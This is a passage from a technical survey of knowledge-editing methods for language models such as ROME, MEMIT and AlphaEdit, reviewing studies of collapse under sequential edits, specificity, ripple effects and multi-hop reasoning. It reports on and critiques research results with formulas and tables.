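A smaller experiment in the MEMIT paper is more informative about storage. Meng and colleagues inserted the results of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J, as facts about which district or state had elected each politician. Efficacy was 100% and generalization 94%. GPT-J came out in 2021, so it can't have stored the seats of people who first won them in 2022. MEMIT can therefore add a fact to layers that never held it. The results show that several early and middle layers can hold an added fact together, but they give little evidence about whether the original facts were spread over the same layers.

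### Collapse under repeated ROME edits

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied what happens when edits accumulate. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with one CounterFact record after another, using four random sets of 1,000. They tested whether the models retained earlier edits and could still do four standard language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review.

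For a while, nearly every new edit worked, but the neighbourhood score fell steadily and the model slowly lost earlier edits. Then, after anything from 100 to 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model forget most of the earlier ones and fail the language tasks, and later edits stopped working. Gupta and colleagues call such an edit a *disabling edit*. It crippled the model even when they applied it first, and it moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. They concluded that disabling edits were a fundamental limitation of ROME.

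Two months later, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced them to the program. The published code used ROME's averaged key, $k_*$, in one part of the formula and $k^o$, the key from the bare prompt with no random text before it, in others:

$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk^o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k^o}.$$

The denominator is always positive when the same key is used throughout, but with two different keys it can come close to zero, which makes the update very large. In the two-neuron example, suppose the bare prompt gives the key $(2, -0.9)$ instead of $(1, 1)$. The denominator drops from 1.5 to 0.1, and the edited matrix sends $(1,1)$ to $(16, 14.5)$ instead of the target $(3, 0)$.

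Gupta and colleagues corrected the code to use the averaged key everywhere. After 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, the combined score was 80.2, compared with 57.5 for the original code, and the sudden collapse was gone. But the neighbourhood score was still only 59.5, compared with 80.6 when each edit was made separately to a fresh copy of the model. The researchers say that gradual degradation remains.

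*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) also attributes collapse to the mismatch between the two keys. Using consistent keys kept the model stable on the facts that had caused collapse, but the edits often failed because the test prompts still produced the bare key. Adding random text before the test prompts raised efficacy to 100%, but generalization was only 17% in GPT-2 XL and 33% in GPT-J. A subject's key can thus depend heavily on whether any text comes before the subject, so an edit at one key may not work in every prompt about it.

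MEMIT held up better than ROME when Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli used each to edit GPT-J one fact at a time. The model lost about a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME, and catastrophic forgetting began only after about 1,400 edits. No MEMIT edit disabled the model when it was the first one applied. The researchers conjectured that MEMIT is more robust because it stores each fact in several layers. ROME's coding error is a simpler explanation for at least the disabling edits, since MEMIT's formula never divides by the overlap between two different keys.

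Explaining gradual forgetting doesn't require a special theory of how facts are stored either, because overlapping keys are enough to cause it, whatever the matrix stored before. In the two-neuron example, ROME's edit to the output for $(1,1)$ also shifts the output for $(0,1)$. If a second ROME edit restores the old output for $(0,1)$, the output for $(1,1)$ moves from $(3,0)$ to $(\tfrac53, \tfrac23)$, which undoes two-thirds of the first edit's change to that output.

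### AlphaEdit: writing where ordinary text has little effect

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this damage by restricting edits to the *null space* of a set of keys, which consists of the directions at right angles to all of them. An update that responds only to those directions leaves the layer's output unchanged for every key in the set.

AlphaEdit estimates the old keys from the same kind of Wikipedia sample as MEMIT. Since real keys reach into nearly every direction to some extent, it treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^\top$ (a measure of how strongly the sampled keys use it) is below 0.01. From these directions it builds a matrix $P$ that removes everything else. With $K_p$ for the keys of earlier edits, the update is

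$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes. MEMIT's sequential formula has $K_0K_0^\top$ in place of $I$ and no $P$. MEMIT therefore trades off harm to old keys against the success of new ones, while AlphaEdit rules out that harm in advance, at least for the sampled keys.

Fang and colleagues tested the method with 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Suresh and Hariharan's *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) repeated the test with the published code. Each cell gives efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores.

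| Model | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54.6 / 51.2 / 52.7 | 94.7 / 85.8 / 60.5 | 99.5 / 94.0 / 66.4 | 99.5 / 94.6 / 66.1 |
| GPT-J | 57.5 / 54.2 / 52.1 | 98.6 / 95.5 / 63.6 | 99.8 / 96.4 / 75.5 | 99.8 / 96.1 / 75.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.4 / 61.4 / 49.4 | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 | 99.3 / 93.4 / 69.0 |

The improvement over MEMIT is large in Llama 3 and modest in GPT-J. Fang and colleagues report that the edited Llama 3 kept its scores on six general language tasks up to 3,000 edits. But the model's neighbourhood score fell from 89.5 to 67.9, although they prove that the method leaves preserved knowledge unchanged. The proof covers only the sampled keys, and the keys of neighbouring subjects presumably share some of the "unused" directions with the edited ones.

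AlphaEdit's design fits poorly with the argument that successful edits show where a model stores facts. It puts the new fact in directions that the sampled text hardly uses and leaves the layer's response to other directions alone. The little-used directions may hold something about rare subjects, since a sample of 100,000 keys misses most of those subjects. Even so, the method gets its good results by avoiding what the layer already does, which is closer to adding a fact than to finding and replacing the old one.

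### The 2026 reproduction

Suresh and Hariharan closely matched the original scores for efficacy, generalization and specificity, but not the scores for generated text. The models' output was often incoherent, which they partly traced to a fault in the code that generates text. Fixing it brought the unedited models' scores close to the published values, but not the edited models' scores. They could not tell whether the editing method or another fault in the code caused the remaining gap.

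Suresh and Hariharan then tried AlphaEdit on newer models. It worked well in Qwen2.5 (99.8% efficacy) and in two small Llama 3.2 models. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, efficacy was only 45%, and accuracy on the zsRE questions used for editing fell from 10.9% to 0.4%. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the hidden state, and they suspect that this distorts the edit. Efficacy in Microsoft's Phi-3 barely changed, but their test gave near-random probabilities for that model even before editing, so the result is weak evidence about AlphaEdit. Neither failure is evidence that these models store facts somewhere else.

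Suresh and Hariharan's longer runs went up to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, all four models they tested had CounterFact scores close to 50, as ROME did in the MEMIT study. At 10,000, efficacy had recovered to 97.8% for GPT-J and 69.4% for Llama 3 8B, but stayed near 48% for GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B. They suggest that the null space may fill up at around 5,000 edits, but leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real.

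The explanation that the null space fills up is doubtful. GPT-J's MLP layers have 16,384 neurons and GPT-2 XL's have 6,400, so such a limit should not affect both models at the same number of edits, and a full null space would not empty after 5,000 more edits. The general decline in Llama 3 8B is easier to believe because it was gradual. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

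### What collapse says about how models hold facts

*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) treats these failures as evidence about how models store facts. It attributes the interference between edits to superposition, in which facts share neurons, and calls this "the fundamental reason for the failure in lifelong editing". The slow loss of specificity fits this account, because an edit to one fact would not disturb thousands of others if each fact had its own weights.

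Superposition explains complete collapse less well, because changes to the editing method can prevent it. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made 10,000 sequential edits without loss on other tasks by stopping the search for each new value earlier and limiting the growth of the edited matrix. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that early edits can help later ones if the method normalizes its search with running statistics from past edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to damage to the main directions of the weight matrix, on which the model's general abilities depend, and reports large improvements from protecting them. These remedies don't change how the model stored its original facts, so collapse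 seems to depend more on how the editing method changes the weights than on where the facts were.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues also found that repeated edits make the edited matrix grow disproportionately, which gives its layer a much larger share of the model's output. They call this "importance hacking". It is direct evidence that some edits succeed by outweighing the other layers, which may still supply the old answer.

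## Specificity: what else changes after an edit

An edit that works by outweighing the rest of the network can also change answers that nobody meant to change. If a layer stores the Space Needle's location as a separate entry, and ROME rewrites only that entry, the model should place the tower in Paris and answer every unrelated question as before. If unrelated answers change too, either the entry was not separate or the edit affected more than the entry.

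The amount of damage a researcher finds after an edit depends on which of the model's other answers they check. Meng and colleagues found damage that showed up clearly when they tested CounterFact's neighbouring subjects but was barely detectable with zsRE's unrelated facts.

### CounterFact+

ROME had barely lowered the CounterFact neighbourhood score, but CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts don't mention the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) tested prompts that do. They used ROME to make a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights place the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and related words such as "Vatican" became more likely. They call this the problem of "loud facts".

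Their benchmark, CounterFact+, changes the neighbourhood prompts to bring out this effect. One CounterFact record changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should still prefer "French" for the neighbourhood prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is". CounterFact+ puts the edited statement before that prompt: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The right answer is still French.

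The table gives the neighbourhood scores on both tests. Each test follows a single edit, including those with MEMIT.

| Model and method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 78 | 52 | 26 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 33 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76 | 14 | 62 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 45 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 83 | 63 | 20 |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 | 25 |
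| GPT-J, ROME | 79 | 33 | 46 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 42 |

ROME and MEMIT do at least as well as constrained fine-tuning on the old specificity test but worse on the new one. Fine-tuning generalizes badly to reworded prompts, though, as Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues acknowledge, so this result doesn't make it the better editor.

The neighbourhood score compares only two words, so it would miss a rise in "Vatican". The researchers therefore also measured the change in the whole distribution over next words, using the KL divergence between the unedited model's probabilities $P$ and the edited model's probabilities $P^*$ on the same prompt:

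$$\mathrm{NKL} = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

In GPT-J, ROME's divergence rose about fivefold between the old and new prompts, from 0.0000035 to 0.000018. MEMIT's rose about elevenfold, from a much lower starting value, and fine-tuning's rose 1.6-fold. On the new prompts, ROME's divergence was about 3.5 times that of fine-tuning.

The absolute values can't be right if the formula sums over all words. A divergence of 0.000018 would limit the average change in any word's probability to about 0.3 percentage points, but on the new prompts ROME turned the true object's average lead of 11 points into a deficit of 12. The published figures look like averages over the roughly 50,000 vocabulary tokens, which would put ROME's true divergence near 0.9. The comparison between methods would be the same either way.

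### Whether the new test is fair

The sentence in front of the prompt can lead even an unedited model to give the false answer. A model that has just read "English" is more likely to write "English" again. Adding the sentence lowered the unedited models' scores by 20 to 26 points, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues attribute the drop to confounding by the prompt, possibly a bias towards recent words.

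CounterFact+ scores alone therefore overstate the damage. Subtracting the unedited model's fall from each edited model's fall gives a better estimate. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's score fell 36 points more than the unedited model's, MEMIT's fell 19 points more, and constrained fine-tuning's fell 7 points more. In GPT-J, the differences were 26, 22 and 5 points. The KL measure is less affected, because it compares two models that have both read the added sentence.

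One objection remains after this correction. The statement placed before the prompt contradicts what the unedited model learned but matches what the edited model now predicts, and a sentence may affect a model's output more when the model assigns it a high probability. A useful control would run the unedited model on the Montesquieu prompt preceded by a true sentence of the same form about a native speaker of English. The published comparison does not include this control.

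Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, asked edited models about other properties of the edited subject, using prompts that name the subject but leave out the false sentence. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, for example, they would ask for its colour. Unedited GPT-J preferred the true answer to the edit's new object in 79.7% of cases, compared with 11.9% after a ROME edit and 25.8% after a MEMIT edit. On average, the ROME-edited model gave the new object a probability of 48.4% on these questions and the right answer 3.3%. The added sentence therefore can't explain the wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also repeated the test with the added sentence on 1,683 facts, and GPT-J's score fell from 62.0 without an edit to 30.4 after ROME, close to the 2023 result.

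### Edits tied to the subject's name

A ROME edit is likely to affect other facts about the same subject, because its key identifies the subject but not the relation. After an edit to a tower's city, the edited layer adds the new value even when the prompt is about the tower's colour. The penalty against essence drift does not cover colour, height or architect.

An independent researcher's informal tests on GPT-2 suggest that whether an edit spreads to other names depends more on how similarly the model represents them than on what they mean. An edit to what "cheese" is made from had no effect on "fromage", the French word for it, but sometimes changed the answer for cheddar, feta or gouda. An edit to "cheddar" seemed to affect answers about "cheese" even more than answers about "cheddar". With the Darrieux edit in place, the model still answered "French" when the prompt described the actress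 through one of her films instead of naming her. The researcher warns that the results varied with the wording of the prompts, so they are better treated as illustrations than as measurements.

To trace how the leak reaches the answer, Wang and colleagues copied internal outputs from the edited GPT-J into the unedited model. Outputs from attention in the middle and upper layers did almost as much harm as those from the edited MLP region. Attention heads at the final token were attending too strongly to the edited subject. When the researchers restored the original attention weights over ten layers, the probability of the inserted object fell by 54.0% on one test and by 89.6% on the other.

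When ROME's search for the value also penalized this excess attention, with the edited layer and key unchanged, GPT-J's score on other properties of the subject rose from 11.9 to 27.8, and its score with the added sentence rose from 30.4 to 49.4. Efficacy hardly changed, and the paraphrase score fell from 99.6 to 96.4. A good part of the leakage therefore comes from the value that ROME writes. But much of it remains, since the score of 27.8 on other properties is still far below the unedited model's 79.7.

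The key also contributes to unwanted changes. Names share features, such as being proper nouns, and an edit that responds to those features will affect many subjects. ROME's correction for common activation patterns may miss these features because the correction is not based on names alone. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) collected the keys of 10,000 subjects, found the directions these keys have most in common, and removed those directions from the key before editing. They also limited the change in value to two directions, one that makes the new answer more likely and one that makes the old answer less likely. They report much better specificity than AlphaEdit in Llama 3, GPT-J and Qwen2.5, with no loss of editing success.

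Several edits to the same subject also interfere with each other, because they all use nearly the same key. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports severe conflicts in such cases and attributes them to the activation statistics meant to protect other facts.

### Damage to related representations

An edit can also disturb subjects that the prompt never mentions. To study this, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 artificial entities arranged in three unrelated circular orders. Each fact states which entity lies one to four steps from another in one of the orders. Before any edit, the model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, and its internal states for the entities formed a ring that matched the circle.

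The researchers then used ROME to replace an entity's neighbour with a false one. Accuracy on facts from an order that the edit should have left unchanged fell by about 2 percentage points when the false answer was one step from the true one, by 67 points when it was two steps away, and by about 75 points when it was three or four steps away. The three orders are independent, so these losses can't be logical consequences of the edit.

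To measure the distortion inside the model, Nishi and colleagues compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

$$R(D_*) = \frac{\|D_* - D_\varnothing\|_F}{\|D_\varnothing\|_F}$$

Here $D_\varnothing$ and $D_*$ are the tables of distances in the unedited and edited models, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The measure rose from about 1.8 for one-step edits to about 28 for four-step edits. In a separate set of edits that corrected the model's mistakes, it accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. Llama 3 8B showed a similar pattern after 36 MEMIT edits to the order of the months. The further the false month was from the true one, the more the ring of months broke up and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

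Nishi and colleagues attribute this fragility to models storing facts in an entangled, compressed way. Entanglement probably plays a part, but the effect of distance has a simpler explanation. ROME's change to every other key is a multiple of the gap between the new value and the old one, and that gap is presumably larger when the new answer is further round the ring. The one-step edits to the same kind of fact in the same small model did little harm, so the size of the change matters a great deal. A two-layer network also has far less room than a large language model to keep an edit apart from other facts.

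### Whether the usual scores measure locality

CounterFact+ changes the prompts but still checks the model against a listed right answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that this practice is flawed. They had another language model judge whether the unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the listed answers to 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions. Llama agreed on only about 33%. Even on those, it reproduced the exact listed wording just 0.5% of the time, because an answer such as "MIT" does not match "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". On the questions it got wrong, it still predicted 37.6% of the answer's tokens when the test supplied the preceding ones, since "Institute of Technology" is easy to guess after "Massachusetts".

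Liu and colleagues prefer to compare the edited model with the unedited one, using the KL divergence and the overlap between the two models' most likely next tokens. To see which scores respond to damage, they made 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT and varied the constant that protects old keys from 150 to 1.5 million. The edit's effect on the protected keys varied more than a thousandfold. The usual neighbourhood comparison stayed between 87.1 and 89.7, against 89.3 without an edit, while the share of prompts on which both models had the same top token ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%.

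The old scores can even improve as a model drifts. After 2,000 zsRE edits with a method called AdaEdit, the token score on questions the edits should not have affected rose from 38.6 to 48.0, but the edited model had the same top token as the original on only 13.8% of them. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit and MEMIT have almost the same specificity by the usual comparison (87.2 and 87.7), but they keep the original model's top token 71.2% and 76.8% of the time, respectively.

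The new measures count any change as damage, even when an edited model has lost no knowledge and only begins its answer with "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts". They also cover only the first token of the answer, a limit that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their case against the old scores is stronger than their case for the new ones, since any measure of change in output should track a setting that restrains change.

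### Which inputs an edit reaches

Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, divide editing into two problems: what to write, and which inputs should receive it. ROME and MEMIT never train the second part, which follows from whatever overlap the keys happen to have. ALOE trains it directly. For each edit, it learns a gate that should open for rewordings of the edited question and stay shut for other questions, including ones about the same subject. The gate controls a vector added to the output of one MLP layer:

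$$F(h) = Wh + U\,g(h)$$

The layer's input is $h$, the columns of $U$ hold the new values, and $g(h)$ gives the opening of each gate.

Li and colleagues tested how well raw hidden states and the learned gates separated questions within an edit's scope from questions outside it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raw hidden states scored only 0.64, while the gates scored 0.998. Across three models and three datasets, between 98.1% and 100% of out-of-scope answers stayed the same after as many as 1,301 edits.

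Generalization suffered, ranging from 21.7% to 47.2%. In a sample of 256 CounterFact edits to Llama 3.1 8B, the gates opened to an average of 0.86 for the original question but only 0.06 for rewordings. This trade-off is not inevitable. On zsRE in Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit reached 89.1% generalization with no loss of locality, although its locality was much worse in the newer models.

### What leakage implies about storage

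The leaks are stronger evidence against the editing methods than against the idea that MLP layers store facts. Wang and colleagues reduced them by changing only how the method searches for the value, Park and colleagues by changing the key and value, and Li and colleagues by adding a gate. All three still edited MLP layers. If the leaks came from looking for facts in the wrong component, these changes should not have worked so well.

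Leakage rules out the strictest form of localized storage, in which each fact has its own weights and an edit changes only those. Meng and colleagues never claimed storage was that localized. They treat a layer as one shared memory, so we would expect some leakage to similar subjects.

It also weakens the case that a ROME edit replaces a stored fact with another of the same kind. After the edit, GPT-J often prefers the new city to the right answer on questions that have nothing to do with location. Before the edit, it presumably did not give "Paris" as the colour of the Eiffel Tower. The original city does not seem to have been tied to the name in this way, so the edit looks more like an override than a rewritten entry.

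Better specificity would not be enough to show that a fact is stored where the edit is made. ALOE has nearly perfect locality, but it leaves the edited layer's original matrix $W$ unchanged, so whatever that layer held about the old fact is still there after the edit.

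## Ripple effects: whether the facts implied by an edit change too

An edit can also change too little. Suppose someone uses ROME to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model should then also place the tower in Italy, include it in a list of Rome's landmarks, and give the same answers when a prompt calls it "la Tour Eiffel". The tower's height and engineer should stay the same, and so should the location of the Louvre. The right answer is sometimes unclear. The tower was built for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris, and the edit doesn't settle whether the fair now took place in Rome.

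Researchers call the changes that should follow from an edit its ripple effects. If a model stores one record of where the Eiffel Tower is and derives related facts from it, an edit to that record should change those facts too. If they stayed the same, that would suggest the edit missed the record. But a model could also learn "in Paris" and "in France" from different sentences and store them as separate associations. An edit could then change exactly the association it targeted and leave the other unchanged.

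### Edits that work in one direction

Meng and colleagues acknowledged that ROME's edits work in only one direction. They wrote that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", for example, so changing both takes two edits.

This failure is expected from ROME's design. ROME computes its key from the subject's name, and a prompt that ends with "landmark in Seattle is" doesn't contain "Space Needle", so the edited layer behaves almost as before. That would happen whether the model stores the reversed sentence separately or uses another layer to derive it from the same record, so the failure can't show which is true.

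Ordinary training gives some independent support for separate storage. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented statements of the form "A is B" and found that the models could not then supply A when given B. This training did not target a particular layer, so one-way recall seems to be common in models that read from left to right, however they acquire a fact.

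*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao et al., 2023) includes the reversed question in a wider test called portability. *OneEdit* (2024), which uses the same measure, lists its three parts: replacing the subject's name with another name for it, reasoning one step from the edited fact, and reversing the relation. Most methods changed the attribute the model gave for the subject but not what it said about the object. The exception was IKE, which changes no weights and puts the new fact in the prompt along with worked examples. It answered over 90% of the reversed questions correctly in both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX.

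Guo, Mao and Guo (*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026) studied models that can use the words on both sides of a gap. They found that in LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, the first attention layer moves the wording of the relation into the position of whichever entity is visible, and MLP layers 1 to 8 then look up the fact. When they let the subject's tokens attend only to the words of the relation, the first attention layer kept 84% of its effect. The key used to look up a fact in such a model therefore includes the relation, while in GPT-2 XL it identifies only the subject.

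The editing method Multi-View Edit hides different parts of a statement, so that the model has to fill in the object from the subject in some versions and the subject from the object in others. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another diffusion model, Dream-7B. Published editors for left-to-right models gained less than three points. However, the method automatically writes the reverse association into the weights as a second edit, so the model did not infer the improved answers from the first.

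### Six kinds of implied fact

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) divides the expected consequences of an edit into six criteria. The table applies them to the Eiffel Tower edit, except for preservation, which needs a relation that can have several objects at once.

| Criterion | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from the meaning of the relation | Rome now contains the Eiffel Tower |
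| Compositionality I | The edited fact combined with a fact about the new object | The tower is in Italy, because Rome is |
| Compositionality II | The edited fact reached from a different subject | The best-known tower by Gustave Eiffel's company is in Rome |
| Subject aliasing | Other names for the subject | "La Tour Eiffel" is in Rome too |
| Preservation | Other objects of the same relation | Giving a person a new sibling leaves the existing siblings in place |
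| Relation specificity | Unrelated facts about the subject | The tower's height is the same |

Four of the criteria require a change, and the other two require that nothing change. The last criterion tests the same thing as the tests on other properties of the edited subject, which ROME and MEMIT mostly failed in GPT-J.

Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, from the fact triples in the Wikidata database. It includes recently changed facts, facts about popular subjects, and randomly chosen ones. They generated the test questions automatically from neighbouring triples and scored a question only if the model already knew the supporting facts. Without that filter, a model that had never learned that Rome is in Italy would fail the compositionality test for a reason unrelated to the edit.

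MEND, ROME and MEMIT all failed to produce consistent changes. The best scores came from a baseline that leaves the model's weights unchanged and, before each question, asks the model to imagine that the new fact is true. *ChainEdit* (2025), a method that uses logical rules to spread an edit to related facts, calls logical generalization the hardest category.

The baseline's success shows that these models can often work out the consequences of a new fact when they read it in the prompt, so a lack of reasoning ability alone doesn't explain the failures of edited models. It also shows that a model can produce ripple effects for a fact that its weights don't hold, so a good ripple score doesn't prove that the fact is stored there.

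### Questions that take several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested consequences two to four steps away from an edit. It used chains of Wikidata triples in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next. For example, WALL-E's creator is Andrew Stanton, his employer is Pixar, and Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville. ChatGPT then wrote three versions of a question that names only the start of the chain, such as "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?"

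The researchers kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact, and changed between one and four facts in each. In the WALL-E example, the edits make James Watt the creator and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing, so the new answer is Beijing. The full set has 9,218 such cases, and the experiments use 3,000 of them. A model gets credit for a case if it correctly answers any of the three versions of the question.

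| Method, GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Whole chain recalled, fact by fact | Multi-hop question | Multi-hop question, steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The unedited GPT-J recalled every fact in every chain but answered only 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly, so an editor can't be expected to do much better. If GPT-J had combined its facts as often after MEMIT's edits as before, it should have answered about 37% correctly (91.3% of 40.5%), but it answered only 7.0%. Vicuna-7B's accuracy also fell, from 30.2% to 6.9% with ROME and 4.9% with MEMIT.

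Zhong and colleagues built a second dataset from real changes in Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023, such as the British prime minister changing from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. Each case has one edit, and most need two steps. ROME's edits worked every time, and GPT-J recalled every fact in the chain in 97.7% of cases, but its accuracy on the multi-hop questions fell from 34.3% to 0.3%. With MEND, accuracy was 16.0%, or 38.2% when the model wrote out its steps. Zhong and colleagues guess that MEND may be especially good at editing certain relations, such as heads of state.

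They conclude that the editing methods are "*hard coding*" new facts into the model, not integrating them as knowledge. That may be right, but part of the result follows from how keys are chosen in ROME and MEMIT. The WALL-E question doesn't mention the University of Glasgow, so an edit keyed to the last token of that name isn't triggered unless the model writes the name down. This would explain why writing out the steps raised ROME's score from 7.4% to 19.9%, though that is still only half the unedited model's score.

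The unedited model never saw the name "Pixar" in the question either, and it still answered two questions in five. There are two likely explanations. Later layers may look up Pixar's headquarters from an internal representation of Pixar, using weights that the edit doesn't touch. Or, because WALL-E is closely linked to Pixar in ordinary text, the model may reach Emeryville without identifying the film's creator, so editing the creator wouldn't be expected to change the answer.

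*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates these cases. Its GPT-J experiments use 240 two-step questions in which the edited fact comes first and 359 in which it comes second. They score the edited step, the unedited step and the whole question separately, and vary the layers edited and the number of redundant edits. An average over all multi-hop questions, like the one in the table, hides the difference between edits whose subject appears in the question and edits whose subject doesn't.

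Zhong and colleagues also built a system, MeLLo, that keeps the edited facts in a separate list outside the model. The model breaks the question into smaller ones and gives a tentative answer to each. A search tool then finds the most relevant entry in the list, and the model revises its answer if the two conflict. GPT-J with MeLLo answered 38.9% of the edited questions correctly, close to the 39.5% it answered before any edit when it wrote out its steps. So GPT-J can use a new fact in a chain of reasoning if it is given the fact as text. When the edits from all 3,000 cases were made at once, accuracy fell to 14.2% with MeLLo and 5.4% with MEMIT.

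One-step portability results look better than these. *Editing Large Language Models* reports scores over 50% for ROME, MEMIT and IKE on one-hop questions, although most other methods struggled. These scores aren't comparable with MQuAKE's because the questions and scoring differ, and a MQuAKE case can depend on four edits at once.

### How an edited answer forms inside the network

Jeong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *STEAM*, examined hidden states to look for the cause of poor portability. They made 1,000 CounterFact edits and compared each edited fact with genuine facts that have the same object. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to London, one such fact might be that the River Thames flows through London. They recorded the final token's hidden state in every layer and projected these states into three dimensions. The states for genuine facts spread out gradually through the layers,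 while those for the edited fact followed a separate path that was visible from the middle layers on.

Jeong and colleagues also converted each layer's hidden state into word probabilities, using the matrix that the model applies at its last layer. The probability of the right answer rose gradually for genuine facts, but for edited facts it jumped in the middle layers and soon levelled off. They interpret this as a shortcut that makes the model produce the target word without its normal process of recall.

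The jump is good evidence that edited and genuine facts differ inside the model, but the interpretation goes a little further than the data. ROME aims for a far higher probability than a typical genuine fact has, and a signal that strong would probably show up earlier in the network wherever it came from. The genuine facts also concern other subjects and usually other relations, so we should expect some separation between the paths. A better test would compare the paths for the same prompt before and after the edit, since the model still answered "Paris" before it.

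Their remedy adds a term to ROME's search that pulls the hidden states towards the average states of the genuine facts. The researchers tested it on CounterFactPlus, a set of reasoning questions from Yao and colleagues (not the similarly named CounterFact+ specificity test). GPT-J's portability score rose from 32.4 to 37.0, with no loss on the other measures. If isolation in the hidden states were the main reason that edits don't spread, reducing it directly should have helped more. But the averaged states may be a poor target for the search.

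### Free answers and forced choices

Most of the tests so far check for a specific consequence of an edit. Two later studies test whether even the edited fact survives when the question is put differently. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) introduced QAEdit, a benchmark made from mainstream question-answering tasks. The paper uses editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers, then tests the model again with a standard evaluation program. It compares this evaluation with the usual practice in editing research on four points: what the prompt contains, how the model generates its answer, where the test cuts the answer off, and how the test scores it.

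Measured accuracy depends heavily on how the model generates its answer. Many editing studies use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier words of an answer while the model predicts each next one. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite the QAEdit study's finding that this substantially inflates accuracy, and they found the same with Llama 3 8B. The table gives efficacy under three scoring methods, the last of which uses another language model to grade the answer.

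| Editor | Correct earlier words supplied | Model writes freely, exact match | Graded by another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 56.6 |

Even the unedited model got 45.7% under teacher forcing, so much of the score comes from the hints that teacher forcing gives. Editors can do better on free answers, at least in diffusion models. Guo and colleagues report that Multi-View Edit made 32.5% of previously wrong QAEdit answers at least partly correct in LLaDA-8B, and 44.6% in Dream-7B. Both figures are still far below editors' scores on the usual tests.

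Gu and colleagues then gave the edited models a multiple-choice question that offered the old answer and the new one, sometimes with a third option, "uncertain". The prompt instructed them to rely on their own memories. One edited model wrote "DC Universe" when it answered freely, as the edit intended, but picked its old answer, "New Gods", from the list. The models picked the new answer at a rate well below their average score on the usual tests. Gu and colleagues call this pattern *surface compliance*.

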